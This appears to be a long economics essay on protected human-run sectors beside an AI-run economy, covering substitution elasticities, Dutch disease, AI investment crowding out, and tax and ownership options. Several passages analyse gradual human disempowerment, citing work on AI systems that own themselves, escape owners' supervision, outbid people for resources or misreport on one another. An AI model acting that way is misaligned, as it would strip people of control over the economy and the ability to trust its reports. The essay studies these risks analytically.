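Electricity sales are about 4% of US GDP, so if electricity producers became 1% less productive, GDP would fall by about 0.04%. Firms keep buying electricity until one more unit is worth only what it costs, so the price measures the value of a small change in supply. Sales include what producers sell to other firms, so the sales shares of all producers add up to more than 100%.

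Sales of electricity and sales at Walmart are each about 4% of US GDP. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, point out that Hulten's theorem therefore treats shocks to the two as equally harmful, although hardly anyone would expect a country to cope as well without electricity as without one chain of shops. They show that the theorem is only an approximation, and that the damage from large shocks depends heavily on how easily buyers can replace what they have lost.

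In their simplest model, each sector has its own workers, who cannot move. If a sector with 4% of sales keeps only a fraction x of its output, and ε is the elasticity of substitution between its output and everything else, then:

New output / old output = (0.04 × x^((ε − 1)/ε) + 0.96)^(ε/(ε − 1))

The elasticities in the following table are illustrative. A value of 5 represents a shop with many rivals, and 0.2 represents an input like electricity.

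| Cut in the sector's output | Loss of total output if ε = 5 | Loss if ε = 1 | Loss if ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| 50% | 2.1% | 2.7% | 11% |
| 90% | 4.2% | 8.8% | 78% |

A 1% cut in output does about the same damage in any of the three sectors, but a 90% cut to the hard-to-replace sector does almost 20 times as much damage as the same cut to the easily replaced one. When the hard-to-replace sector's output halves, buyers bid up the price of what remains so much that the sector's share of spending jumps from 4% to 40%. The share was low before because the input was plentiful, and it rises only once the shortage has begun.

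Baqaee and Farhi applied this reasoning to the oil shocks of the 1970s. Hulten's theorem implies that the shocks reduced world output by 0.23%. Allowing for the rise in oil's share of sales as it became scarce raises the estimate to 0.61%. Baumol's cost disease works through the same mechanism over a longer period. Between 1948 and 2014, sectors with weak productivity growth gained a larger share of sales, which reduced cumulative US productivity growth by about 20 percentage points.

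The damage is much smaller if other people can do the work. Suppose electricity producers became half as productive. At an elasticity of 0.2, total output would fall by 11% if no workers could join them from other industries, but by 3.6% if workers from any industry could. A law that lets only licensed people do a job prevents such moves, which makes a shortage of those people more harmful. Workers can also change jobs more easily over several years than over a few weeks, so a sector's power to disrupt the economy is likely to be greatest at the start of a strike or shortage.

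Baqaee and Farhi also distinguish sectors from the firms within them. Customers of one failed firm can usually go to its competitors, even if nothing could replace the whole sector. Closing one school is a local problem, but closing all of them would keep many parents at home.

Economists still disagree about how hard particular inputs are to replace. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, they made conflicting forecasts of how losing Russian energy would affect Germany. Gosselin (2026), in *Sector-Specific Substitution and the Effect of Sectoral Shocks*, notes that small differences in the assumed elasticity of substitution greatly changed the projected damage. He estimated separate elasticities for 66 US industries and found that a single figure for all of them understates how easily the typical industry can switch between inputs. In his model, using the separate estimates lowers the economic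 cost of fluctuations in individual sectors by 17.7%. It also makes prices respond more to a shock to imported oil and less to a shock to imported semiconductors. An average elasticity is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular sector is indispensable.

### When a small share means a sector is dispensable

A sector can have a small share of spending because its output is abundant, as with light, or because buyers have good alternatives. The output of a protected human-run sector of fixed size doesn't become abundant as the economy grows. If its customers pay market prices and its share of spending still collapses, they have probably found substitutes.

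In the two-sector example, the human-run sector has 5.3% of spending after 30 years at an elasticity of 2. Losing half of its output would reduce total output by about 3%, and losing all of it by about 10%. At an elasticity of 0.5, the sector has 83% of spending, and losing half of its output would reduce total output by 45%.

The AI-run sector is in the opposite position because its output becomes abundant. At an elasticity of 0.5, it ends with only 17% of spending, but if its output fell back to where it was 30 years earlier, total output would fall by 76%. People could receive most of the income in such an economy and still depend heavily on AI systems. Their high nominal share would give them purchasing power, but not the stronger bargaining position in a dispute over whether those systems keep running.

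This reasoning fails for free public services, because ministers set their budgets and no market price shows what users would pay for a little more. A hospital system with 5% of spending might be easy to replace, or indispensable and underfunded. Finding out would require estimating what happens when hospitals close, including how well and how quickly machines could take over.

### Owning AI-run firms without running them

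All these measures classify economic activity by who does the work and leave out who owns the firms. Ownership is the basis of a strong objection to the argument for disempowerment. If people owned the AI-run sector, they could spend its profits as they liked and tell their AI systems what to build, so humanity would still command most of the economy's resources while running very little of it. Shareholders already receive dividends from companies they have never visited, and a retired person can live on a pension fund without choosing any of its investments.

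The objection shows that a shrinking human-run sector is not enough to disempower people. But income from ownership goes only to owners. In the example with an elasticity of 2, suppose the owners of AI-run firms receive all of the firms' income. If everyone holds an equal stake, people together receive 100% of the economy's income while running about 5% of it. If one person in a hundred owns all the AI-run firms, the other 99 share the remaining 5% of income.

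Living on income from property also makes people more dependent on the state that enforces their claims. A worker who loses her savings can still earn a wage, but someone whose labour is worth little has nothing to start again with if their shares become worthless or a hostile government seizes them. Taxing AI-run firms and distributing the proceeds would spread the income more evenly, but people would depend on the state in the same way.

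Another reply is that owners may keep legal title but lose practical control. British monarchs once decided how to spend much of the country's tax revenue. The tax authority still collects it in the king's name, but he has almost no say in how it is spent. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms to let AI systems choose investments, suppliers and staff, and they doubt that people could supervise work that is so fast, extensive and complex. They add that some AI systems might effectively own themselves, in which case no human shareholder would receive the profits.

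Owners can delegate decisions without losing control. Shareholders today understand little of what managers do, but they can replace managers who perform badly and hire auditors to check the accounts. AI advisers could help ordinary owners do this better. Much therefore depends on whether AI systems reliably pursue their owners' interests, including when they report on one another. If they do, the main danger for most people is narrow ownership. Otherwise, even broad ownership might give people an income but little say over how the economy develops.

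Who owns AI-run firms is a separate question from how much weight a protected school or hospital has. A teacher with shares in an AI company could become rich while her school lost its influence over suppliers and ministers. Her wealth would help the school only if she, or the government that taxed her, spent some of it there.

### Which measure fits which kind of influence

No single share measures every kind of influence a sector or its workers can have. Farming, for example, has kept political weight far out of proportion to its share of output. The nominal share is the best general guide to influence that depends on money, but influence that depends on numbers of people or on stopping production requires other measures.

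| Route to influence | Most useful measure | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Buying power | Nominal share, plus what people in the sector earn from property | A public service can spend only what the government gives it |
| Tax revenue | Taxes that the sector pays minus the subsidies it receives, as a share of public revenue | A large sector that lives on subsidies contributes little |
| Lobbying | Money available for politics, compared with what opponents have | A small, well-organised group can outspend a large one |
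| Withholding work | Output lost if the sector stops, which depends on its nominal share and on how easily buyers can replace it | The loss usually shrinks as buyers find alternatives |
| Votes | Employment share, plus the families and users who would vote with the workers | People in the same sector may want different things |
| Force | Number of people willing to resist, and control of weapons, energy and computing power | Legal control may not amount to practical control |
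| Investment decisions | Share of capital that people own and can actually direct | Ownership may be narrow, or AI systems may make the decisions |

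## Competition for labour, energy and capital during an AI boom

A protected school or hospital buys its electricity, buildings and equipment in the same markets as AI companies, and it recruits some of the same workers. When one industry booms, it can bid these inputs away from everyone else. Economists have studied this mostly in countries that struck oil, gas or minerals, and they call the resulting decline of other industries Dutch disease. In the AI boom the effect has so far been small in most markets, but it could become large wherever supply can't grow.

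### Two effects of a boom

*Booming Sector and De-Industrialisation in a Small Open Economy* (Corden and Neary, 1982) divides an economy into three sectors. The booming sector (energy, in the paper's example) and manufacturing sell at world prices, which a small country cannot influence. Services don't cross borders, so local supply and demand determine their price. The boom begins when better technology makes the energy sector more productive.

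During an energy boom, energy firms can afford higher wages and attract workers from manufacturing and services. Corden and Neary call this the resource movement effect. The country also becomes richer and spends part of its extra income on services, which is the spending effect. Services become more expensive relative to traded goods, either because local prices rise or because the currency strengthens. Both effects hurt manufacturers, who have to match the higher wages but can't charge more than their foreign competitors.

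If workers can change sectors but capital can't, an energy boom always shrinks manufacturing. Services lose workers to the energy sector but gain customers, so their output can rise or fall. It is certain to rise if the energy sector employs nobody, and certain to fall if people spend none of their extra income on services. Real wages could fall despite the boom, because workers pay more for services.

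Over a longer period capital moves too, and the resource movement effect alone can make manufacturing grow. This happens if manufacturing uses more capital per worker than services do and the two can exchange capital. When energy firms hire workers away, services contract and release capital that factories can use. If labour and capital can both move between all three sectors, Corden and Neary find only a weak presumption that manufacturing will decline.

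Corden and Neary's model can also apply to a booming sector that doesn't extract natural resources. They mention technologically advanced industries that displaced older ones in Ireland, Japan and Switzerland, and an AI-run sector could have similar effects.

### Dutch gas

In the Netherlands, the spending effect caused most of the damage. Kremers (1986), in *De verzoekingen van onze aardgasrijkdom* ("The temptations of our natural gas wealth"), notes that gas production needed few workers. Even the initial investment, including the pipeline network, never exceeded a few percent of national investment. The country's coal mines closed, eliminating more than 50,000 jobs, so the energy industry as a whole hardly competed for labour.

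Most of the gas money went to the government, which spent it. Gas supplied 3% of government revenue in the early 1970s and 17% in 1980. Much of the growth in spending went to public services and social security. Employment in the public and semi-public sector rose from 605,000 in 1963 to 1.07 million in 1983, while the number of people earning their income in the private sector fell from 3.56 million to 3.24 million. Between 1974 and 1978, jobs in medical services grew by 3.9% a year and jobs in industry fell by 2.8% a year.

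Dutch industry faced rising wages and a strong guilder. Labour costs rose from 72.5% of industry's value added in the mid-1960s to 92% in 1979–83, leaving little for profit. In services, the share hardly changed. Part of the pressure came from the Dutch system of setting wages, which took account of national productivity, including that of the gas sector, where very few people produced an enormous amount. If a country today tied pay to a productivity index that included AI-run firms, human-run employers would have to raise pay to match growth they had not contributed to.

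It isn't clear how much of this was due to gas. Kremers points out that Dutch industry declined at about the same pace as Belgian industry until 1978, and fell behind countries without their own energy supplies only after that. Econlib is more sceptical of gas's role, because unemployment soared throughout Western Europe in the 1970s. The evidence on the currency is better. The guilder's real value rose significantly in the 1960s while the Belgian and German currencies were broadly stable, according to Bruegel's *The new Dutch disease* (2012). Dutch exports other than gas suffered in that decade, but *The Dutch Disease* (2006) describes the problem as short-lived.

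### Australian mining

During Australia's mining boom, the world price of the country's mining exports more than tripled in a decade, and mining investment rose from 2% of GDP to 8%, according to *The Effect of the Mining Boom on the Australian Economy* (2014), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper. The paper uses a detailed model of the economy to estimate what would have happened without the boom.

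| Measure | Estimated effect of the boom by 2013 |
|---|---|
| Household disposable income per person | +13% |
| Real wages | +6% |
| Exchange rate | +40% |
| Manufacturing output | −5% |
| Manufacturing jobs | −9% |
| Agricultural exports (after a decade) | −20% |

Manufacturers lost less than farmers at first because they could sell equipment and materials to the mines. Once the mines were built, this demand would fade and the strong currency would do more harm. *The Effect of the Mining Boom on the Australian Economy* projected that the boom would lower manufacturing output by 13% by 2016. Even so, the boom added only slightly to a decades-long decline in manufacturing's share of the economy.

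Housing became scarce because richer households wanted more of it and builders couldn't supply it quickly. Higher interest rates after 2009 also discouraged construction. Vacancy rates dropped and rents rose rapidly, whereas without the boom rents would have roughly kept pace with inflation. Prices of most other locally produced goods and services changed little because their producers could expand.

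These cases leave open whether the decline of other industries is a problem. *Dutch Disease* (Ebrahimzadeh, 2017) explains that if the new income is permanent, moving workers out of exporting industries may simply be how a country adapts to being richer. But workers have to find new jobs, and a country may lose skills that people learn only by doing the work. Kremers argues that the Dutch could not close the electronics company Philips, reopen it ten years later and expect it to be at the forefront of its industry. A human-run industry that shut down during an AI boom might be just as hard to revive.

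### Human-run sectors beside a boom

Human-run businesses that sell at world prices are in the same position as Dutch manufacturers during the Netherlands' natural gas boom. For example, an animation studio that employs human artists and sells its films abroad would pay more for rent, electricity and technicians, but foreign buyers would have no reason to pay more for the films. A stronger currency would also mean that each foreign sale brought in less money in the studio's home currency. A law guaranteeing the studio's survival would then require a growing subsidy.

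Local services can compete better for workers if people with AI shares spend their gains on them. Restaurants, private tutors and childcare providers can then raise their prices and pay their staff more. A school that charges no fees gets nothing from such spending unless the government passes on some of its extra revenue, as the Dutch government did with revenue from gas.

Extra revenue may not be enough for schools to keep their teachers during a boom. Marchand and Weber (2020), in *How Local Economic Conditions Affect School Finances, Teacher Quality, and Student Achievement*, studied public schools during the Texas shale oil and gas boom. A conference version, *The Local Effects of the Texas Shale Boom on Schools*, reports that private wages rose by 24% and that the property tax base in shale districts grew by over $1 million per student. The districts cut their tax rates and still spent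 more, but most of the extra money went to buildings and debt payments, and none to teachers. More teachers left, less experienced ones replaced them, and test scores fell relative to districts without shale.

The Texas schools had more money, and no law prevented them from offering higher pay, so a guarantee of their existing budget would not have helped keep their teachers. But Texas may not be typical. *Public Education Impacts of Unconventional Oil and Gas Development* (Zachary and Ratledge, 2017) reviewed 15 studies and found that the effects on schools varied substantially between states.

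An AI boom could affect labour markets and currencies differently from a drilling boom. Data centres need many electricians during construction but few workers afterwards, so competition for staff might be temporary. If AI also displaced workers from offices and shops, schools might find it easier to recruit, even as their electricity became more expensive. A country that exported AI services might see its currency strengthen, but if every country had a boom at once, their currencies could not all rise against one another.

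### What a fixed budget buys

A protected sector with a guaranteed budget can still shrink when input prices rise, because the same money buys less. Suppose a clinic has a fixed budget of $10 million and spends $7 million on staff, $1 million on energy and $2 million on buildings and equipment. If the price of energy doubles and buildings and equipment become 25% more expensive, the same inputs cost $11.5 million even though wages haven't changed, so the budget buys only 87% of them.

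If the law also forbids the clinic to cut staff, the clinic has $3 million left for energy, buildings and equipment that now cost $4.5 million, enough for two-thirds of what it had before. A government could report that it had kept its promises on funding and jobs while patients waited longer because there were too few scanners and treatment rooms.

If the budget rose with general inflation of 5%, to $10.5 million, the clinic would still be $1 million short. Rising wages, the source of Baumol's cost disease, would widen the gap.

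Some of these price rises have begun. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), finds that AI demand has raised the prices of memory chips and other goods that data centres need. Software prices have also risen, perhaps partly because products now include AI features. Together these increases were large enough to raise headline inflation. A school that buys laptops and software pays the higher prices whether or not it uses AI.

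### The size of the AI investment boom

Goldman Sachs economists estimated in August that US companies will invest about $600 billion in AI in 2026. That is about 2% of GDP and 10% of business fixed investment, according to Axios' *Quantifying the AI boom crowding-out effect*. Goldman Sachs puts the worldwide total at around $1 trillion.

Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, uses a broader definition that includes all data centres, computers and communications equipment, and estimates roughly $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of US GDP. About 1.3 percentage points of that is above the 2015 to 2022 trend, and this portion is a better measure of the boom than the total.

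In *Financing the AI boom*, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) calculated in January that AI investment had risen by about 1% of US GDP. That increase was similar in size to the American shale boom and half the size of the rise in technology investment in the 1990s. The AI boom is still small compared with Australia's mining boom and Japan's commercial property boom in the 1980s, which were more than five times as large relative to GDP.

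Furman used the Federal Reserve's main model of the US economy to estimate the effect of the extra spending on building and equipping data centres. He found that it had raised GDP by only about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026, assuming that 75% of the money went on imports, which add nothing to US output. The accompanying rise in share prices had a similar effect because it encouraged people to spend more. Together, they raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points.

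Imports also explain why the boom has taken so little from other American industries. Of the extra investment, which equals 1.3% of GDP, about 1 percentage point was spent on foreign equipment, so only about 0.3 points went to American workers and materials. In Corden and Neary's terms, the resource movement effect has been small, as it was for Dutch gas, and much of the spending effect has come through the stock market. This applies to the US, but the countries that make the chips supply the labour, land and electricity for them.

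### How much investment AI has crowded out

AI investment could heavily crowd out other investment by raising interest rates. Krugman (2026) argues in *AI Versus Everything Else* that when an economy is near full employment, a surge in private borrowing raises rates just as a government deficit does. AI companies mostly buy chips that lose their value within a few years, so borrowing costs matter less to them than to people who build houses and offices, and the builders make most of the cuts in investment. Other investment rose during the 1990s technology boom, mainly because foreign capital poured into the US, but Krugman sees no such inflow now.

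AI companies are also borrowing more. The largest cloud companies' capital spending will exceed their operating cash flow for the first time in 2026, according to *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026). Major AI infrastructure borrowers issued $121 billion in US corporate bonds in 2025, up from an average of $28 billion a year from 2020 to 2024 (The National, *AI boom adds to inflation pressure as data centre energy costs surge*).

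Other investment has weakened. Furman finds that private investment, excluding data centres, computers and communications equipment, fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Adjusted for costs, spending on non-residential construction other than data centres and power fell by 13% in a year. Factory construction fell by 22%, and office and warehouse construction each fell by 13%.

Goldman economists Jessica Rindels and David Mericle find a much smaller effect. They estimate that AI borrowing has raised other companies' borrowing costs by 0.05 percentage points, which may have reduced non-AI investment by $10 billion. They conclude that people have exaggerated both AI's contribution to growth and the harm to other activity.

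A fall of 0.7% of GDP is about $235 billion a year, more than 20 times Goldman's figure of $10 billion. Much of the gap arises because Goldman's figure covers only the effect of higher borrowing costs. Axios reports two other channels but gives no dollar figure for either. Companies that pay for AI services may cut their other technology spending, and builders move workers and equipment to data centres because gross margins there are more than twice as high as on non-technology projects.

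Furman's figures include declines that AI didn't cause. Some of the fall in factory construction may reflect the end of an earlier rush to build chip factories, which federal subsidies had encouraged. Spending may also have risen in dollars even where it fell as a share of GDP, because GDP has grown.

Krugman considers AI the main cause of the rise in long-term interest rates. In June, the investment firm Pimco called that idea overstated and attributed the rise mostly to the war with Iran and expectations about the Federal Reserve. Pimco's analysis predates the increase Krugman was writing about, so it doesn't refute him. But no one has yet shown that AI borrowing caused most of the fall in other investment. The evidence that builders have moved to data centre projects is stronger.

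The pressure is much greater near the data centres. Construction costs in the main data centre regions rose about twice as fast as the national average in the year to May 2026, according to *Data Centre boom raises costs across Construction markets* (Iacobacci, 2026). Developers are competing for electricians, heating and cooling technicians and construction managers, and some other projects have fallen behind schedule. The national average effect of 0.05 percentage points on loans therefore understates the pressure on, for example, a school district in Northern Virginia that needs a new roof.

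Average American electricity bills rose by 7% during 2025, at least partly because of data centres, according to The Economist's *How America’s AI boom drives growth*. Data centres in Northern Virginia used more than a quarter of the power that the state's main utility produced the year before. American electricity demand was nearly flat for 15 years but has since grown by 2.1% a year, largely because of data centres, according to the US Energy Information Administration.

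In 2025 Furman made a rough guess that without the AI boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices would have let other sectors make up about half of the lost growth (Fortune, 2025). His guess illustrates how an investment boom's gross contribution to GDP can be far larger than its net contribution.

### Inputs that can't expand

Whether competition for an input hurts other users depends on how far its supply responds to price. Suppose new data centres want electricity equal to 10% of current supply, whatever it costs, and other users cut their consumption by 2% for each 10% rise in price. The result is approximately:

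| Extra supply for each 10% rise in price | Rise in price | Cut in other users' consumption |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 10% |
| 2% | 25% | 5% |
| 10% | 8% | 1.7% |

Other users have to give up everything the data centres take if supply doesn't increase, but if supply responds strongly, they lose little and the price barely changes. This difference is how the same Australian boom could raise rents without changing most local prices.

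The inputs to AI most likely to be fixed are grid connections and suitable land. Van Nieuwerburgh writes that access to reliable power, transmission capacity and sites has become as important to AI's expansion as progress in chips and models. Companies can train models in remote places with cheap energy, but Collyns (2026) points out in *Data Centers* that the data centres answering users' requests need to be near cities to avoid delays. There they compete with homes, schools and hospitals. Local opposition makes new sites even scarcer.

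Data centres could need very large amounts of electricity and capital. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that American companies will complete 183 gigawatts of data centres by 2032, which would use about as much electricity as all American homes do now. Investment would average 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, more than in the American railway, electrification or highway booms. Such forecasts are uncertain, and the International Energy Agency's scenarios for worldwide data-centre capacity in 2030 range from 158 to 305 gigawatts, compared with 97 in 2025.

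### Outbidding people for land and energy

If AI-run companies kept growing much faster than people's incomes, they could eventually price people out of the inputs that both need. Kulveit and his co-authors describe this as one route to absolute disempowerment, and it could happen without any hostility toward people.

Suppose people and human-run organisations spend $90 billion on a fixed supply of electricity and AI companies spend $10 billion, so the human share is 90%. If AI companies' spending rises to $810 billion and human spending stays the same, the price rises ninefold and the human share falls to 10%. A school guaranteed the same energy budget in dollars could then buy only one-ninth as much electricity as before.

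The usual reply is that high prices encourage more supply. If the supply of electricity in this example also grew ninefold, the price would return to its starting level and people could buy as much as before. Supply has begun to respond on a small scale. Spending on power construction, including oil and gas, rose by 6% in the past year, while spending on most other construction fell. Apprenticeships and agreements between states to recognise each other's licences have slightly eased the shortage of building workers. Michael Pearce of Oxford Economics thinks memory chip prices could fall quickly once production catches up, as they have in the past. Restrepo goes further and argues that the AI growth driving up demand would also help to expand the supply of land and energy.

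The reply is convincing for chips, and probably for energy over several decades. It is weaker for energy over a few years, because data centre operators can need power long before anyone can build the power stations and transmission lines to supply it. It is weakest for land near cities, because taller buildings can make better use of a site but can't increase the number of sites close to a particular hospital.

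People who own land or power stations would gain from the higher prices and might be able to keep bidding, unlike tenants or a school on a fixed budget.

A government could instead protect a sector in kind, by reserving land or a set amount of electricity for it. The sector would keep these resources whatever happened to prices, but the protection would become increasingly expensive to maintain. If the law reserved 90% of the electricity in the example for people, and AI companies still spent $810 billion on the remaining 10%, they would be paying 81 times the original price. Anyone with reserved electricity could then profit greatly by selling it to AI companies, so both would have a strong reason to lobby for permission to trade.

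## Paying for protected services as the tax base shifts to AI

When staff, energy and buildings become more expensive, a school or hospital needs a larger budget to stay the same size, and most of that money comes from taxes. European governments tax wages more heavily than profits, so if AI moves income from workers to the owners of machines, tax revenue could grow more slowly than the economy. A government that has promised a protected service of fixed size may still find it easier to afford, but one that has promised the service a fixed share of the economy would need to raise taxes or cut other spending.

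### The budget identity

*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, a November 2026 paper by the economists Bastani, Graetz, Pla and Nordström Skans, starts from the primary deficit, which is the government's deficit before interest payments. As a share of value added (roughly GDP), the deficit is:

Deficit = E − t_L × L − t_K × (1 − L) − t_C × (1 − E) − other items

E is the share of value added that goes to public services, and L is the labour share. The tax rates on labour income, capital income and private consumption are t_L, t_K and t_C. "Other items" are the remaining taxes minus pensions, other cash benefits and the rest of government spending. Bastani and colleagues keep these constant as a share of value added.

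Their figures for the EU's 27 countries in 2023 give:

| Term | Calculation | Share of value added |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on public services | | 18.3% |
| Tax on labour income | 37.0% of 51.9% | 19.2% |
| Tax on capital income | 19.6% of 48.1% | 9.4% |
| Tax on private consumption | 19.6% of 81.7% | 16.0% |

The three taxes raise far more than public services cost because they also pay for pensions and other benefits. The consumption figure is too high because the model taxes everything the market sector produces, but a more realistic rate does not reverse any of the EU results.

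Labour's tax rate is 17.4 percentage points higher than capital's, so each point the labour share loses adds about 0.17 points to the deficit. An extra point of spending on public services adds about 1.2 points, because private consumption falls by one point and the government loses the tax on it.

### How automation affects the budget

The model has a market sector and a public-service sector, which covers education, health care, social work, public administration and defence. At the start, machines do 54% of the tasks in the market sector and 22% of those in public services. AI lets machines do more. Moving a task from a worker to a machine initially saves 20% of its cost.

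Firms can rent any amount of capital at a fixed world price, but the number of workers is fixed. When automation makes production cheaper, competing firms bid up wages until the saving is gone. Public services then become more expensive relative to market goods (Baumol's cost disease), because they rely more on labour and probably automate more slowly.

In the benchmark scenario, machines take over a further 5% of all market tasks and 2.5% of all public-service tasks. Wages rise by 2.8%, the relative cost of public services by 1.5% and capital income by 23%. Output grows by about 12%.

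Suppose the government provides as many services as people would buy at cost. Services then grow by 11.3%, and the deficit rises by 0.87% of value added. The shift of income toward capital accounts for 0.79 points of the rise, and the growing share of spending on services accounts for only 0.09. Tax revenue still grows, by about 10.5% on these figures, but the economy grows faster.

The deficit rises in all 27 countries, and it rises most where the gap between the two tax rates is widest. It rises by 1.43 points in Slovakia, where the gap is 29 percentage points, and by 0.41 points in Luxembourg, where the gap is 7.

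### What each kind of promise costs

The same automation can improve or worsen the budget, depending on how many services the government provides:

| Amount of public services | Growth in services | Share of value added (initially 18.3%) | Change in deficit, as % of value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as before | 0% | 16.3% | −1.5 |
| As much as possible without a larger deficit | 7.3% | 17.6% | 0 |
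| Enough to keep the same share | 11.0% | 18.3% | +0.8 |
| What people would choose | 11.3% | 18.4% | +0.9 |

The constant-share row is not in the paper but follows from its equations.

The first row, protection in absolute terms, is a small-scale example of a protected human-run sector. The government keeps its promise in full, including paying the higher cost of staff, and nobody receives fewer lessons or operations than before. But private consumption grows by 17%, and public services' share of value added falls by about 2 points. The smaller share saves the government 2.45 points, while the shift toward capital income costs it 0.91 points, so the deficit shrinks by 1.5 points.

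Faster AI-driven growth helps a finance ministry even as it reduces the protected sector's share of the economy. The ministry should find it fairly easy to keep the sector at a guaranteed fixed size, but at current tax rates it cannot guarantee the sector's share without borrowing more or cutting something else.

At the 7.3% growth in the second row, services improve in real terms without adding to the deficit, but by less than people want. Across the paper's nine main scenarios, affordable growth ranges from 1.1% to 19.9% and is always lower than growth in demand.

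Keeping public services human-run would cost the budget little in this model. If the market sector automates as before but public services automate no further, the affordable growth in services falls from 7.3% to 6.0%. With services of fixed size, the deficit shrinks by 1.3 points instead of 1.5. If services follow demand, the deficit rises slightly less, by 0.83 points instead of 0.87, because automating them would have moved more income to lightly taxed capital. These figures are for a single, moderate round of automation, and a much wider productivity gap between the two sectors would make human-run services far more expensive.

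Governments could also fund growing services by limiting increases in cash benefits, which equal 17.6% of value added. In the benchmark scenario, that share falls by about 2.0 percentage points if benefits rise only with consumer prices, and by 1.5 points if they rise with wages. Either reduction would more than cover the 0.87-point increase in the deficit. People living on state pensions would not lose purchasing power, but their share of the economy would fall.

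### When the owners live abroad

So far in the model, residents own all the machines. But European countries might depend on AI systems owned by foreign companies, so Bastani and colleagues consider a case where residents keep their existing capital and foreign investors finance everything that automation adds.

| | Deficit if services are fixed | Deficit if services follow demand |
|---|---|---|
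| Residents own all capital | −1.5 | +0.9 |
| Foreigners own the new capital and pay tax where it is used | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| Foreigners own the new capital and pay no tax where it is used | +2.9 | +2.9 |

The saving from fixed services disappears in both foreign-ownership cases. Foreign owners spend their income abroad, so the country where the machines operate collects no consumption tax on it. If the country cannot tax the profits either, the deficit rises by 2.9 points under both rules. Residents' incomes then grow only through wages, so demand for public services hardly grows.

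A country can have a booming AI-run sector and still find a school system of constant size harder to fund if the sector's profits belong to people abroad. GDP includes those profits, so it would be a misleading measure of the country's ability to fund its schools.

### How far the model applies

Bastani and colleagues describe their scenarios as illustrations, not forecasts. In the benchmark, labour's share of income falls by about as much as the global corporate labour share fell between 1975 and 2012. The most extreme main scenario raises output by 31% to 36%, far less than the tenfold growth that would make a protected sector a tiny share of the economy.

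The budget identity gives a rough idea of what would happen beyond that range. If all labour income became capital income and tax rates stayed the same, revenue from the three taxes would fall from about 45% of value added to 36%. In an economy ten times larger, that would still be eight times as much revenue. A service of fixed size would be easy to fund even if its costs doubled or tripled.

But this calculation assumes that residents own the capital and spend all the income it earns. The model has no investment, so everything the economy produces counts as consumption. An AI-run sector that used most of its output to build more data centres would pay little consumption tax, and revenue could fall much further.

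The model also assumes that everyone who loses work to a machine finds another job at the going wage. If unemployment rose, governments would collect less tax on labour and pay more in benefits. Wages might fall too. If capital cannot increase, which may be realistic in the short run, wages drop by 9% to 10% in the benchmark scenario and output grows by only 0.6%. The deficit then shrinks by 0.3 points if services stay fixed and grows by 0.5 points if they follow demand.

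AI could help teachers and doctors do more without replacing them, which would make public services cheaper and ease the pressure on the budget.

### Proposals for taxing an AI-heavy economy

Raising taxes on wages can't replace the lost revenue indefinitely. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, calculate the most that a labour tax can raise as a share of output:

Maximum revenue / output = L / (1 + e × L)

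L is again the labour share, and e measures how strongly people reduce their work when tax lowers their take-home pay. If e is 0.5 and labour earns 60% of income, a tax on labour can raise at most 46% of output. If labour earns 10%, the maximum is 9.5% of output, and collecting that much would require a tax rate of 95%.

Revenue from taxes on wages might not fall, since total wages may rise even as their share of income shrinks. In the European benchmark, labour-tax receipts grow by 2.8%, while the cost of a fixed set of services grows by 1.5%. A government that only wanted to keep schools and hospitals at their present size might not need to tax AI income more heavily, if wages didn't fall.

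Korinek and Lockwood recommend relying mainly on consumption taxes in an economy where people own the machines but earn little from work. People pay these taxes whether their money comes from wages, shares or land. A constant rate also gives people no reason to spend now instead of saving, whereas taxing ordinary profits discourages investment. Korinek and Lockwood calculate that a US consumption tax would need a rate of roughly 37.5% to replace all current taxes.

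A protected service funded by a consumption tax would benefit from AI only to the extent that residents spent their gains from it. An owner who reinvested 90% of their income would pay the tax on only the remaining 10%.

Several proposed taxes target AI more directly. A token tax applies to the text or images an AI system generates, and a robot services tax applies to work robots do, such as cleaning or personal care. Korinek and Lockwood support both if only final consumers pay them, because the taxes then work like a sales tax. They are much more cautious about taxes on robots or computing power, which make production more expensive and discourage firms from expanding it. They think these should at most supplement other taxes while people are still the main consumers.

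They also favour taxing economic rents, returns above what is needed to make an investment worthwhile. Landowners collect rents because nobody can make more land. Owners of radio spectrum, satellite orbits or unique datasets may also collect them, as may AI companies with little competition. A tax on rents doesn't discourage production, so in principle the rate could approach 100%. In practice, it is hard to tell rents from the rewards for risky investments that succeeded.

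#### Taxing AI systems that own capital

Consumption taxes would fail if AI systems absorbed most of the economy's output for their own purposes. Korinek and Lockwood model an extreme case where an AI system owns all capital, uses some of its resources for its own goals and reinvests the rest. Each year the government takes a fixed fraction of what the system would have reinvested, and people live on the proceeds. Taking more raises people's consumption now but leaves less capital to tax later.

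In the simplest version, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4% a year. If the AI system's capital would grow by 20% a year without the tax, both the capital and the revenue grow by about 15% with it. If people are less willing to put off consumption, the best rate in the same example is about 11%, and revenue grows by 7% a year.

A school budget fixed as a share of this revenue would grow as fast as the AI-run economy, while one of fixed size would soon be a negligible part of the revenue. Either way, people would depend on the government's ability to tax a system that owned everything else, an ability Korinek and Lockwood take for granted.

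#### Public ownership

Governments could also own part of the AI-run sector. A sovereign wealth fund that held shares in AI companies would earn a lot if AI transformed the economy and little if progress stalled, so it would insure the budget against the loss of labour taxes. Korinek and Lockwood also discuss windfall clauses, in which companies voluntarily commit to sharing exceptional profits, and Universal Basic Capital, which would give everyone a stake in AI companies. Universal Basic Capital would provide money for schools only if the government taxed it.

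*When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (Nayebi, 2026) estimates how productive AI would have to become before a government could fund a payment to the public worth 11% of US GDP. If the government captures about 15% of AI income through taxes or ownership, AI has to be about 5.6 times as productive at automatable tasks as automation was before AI. If it captures 33%, AI has to be 3.2 times as productive. Complete nationalisation would lower the requirement further, but by a smaller amount.

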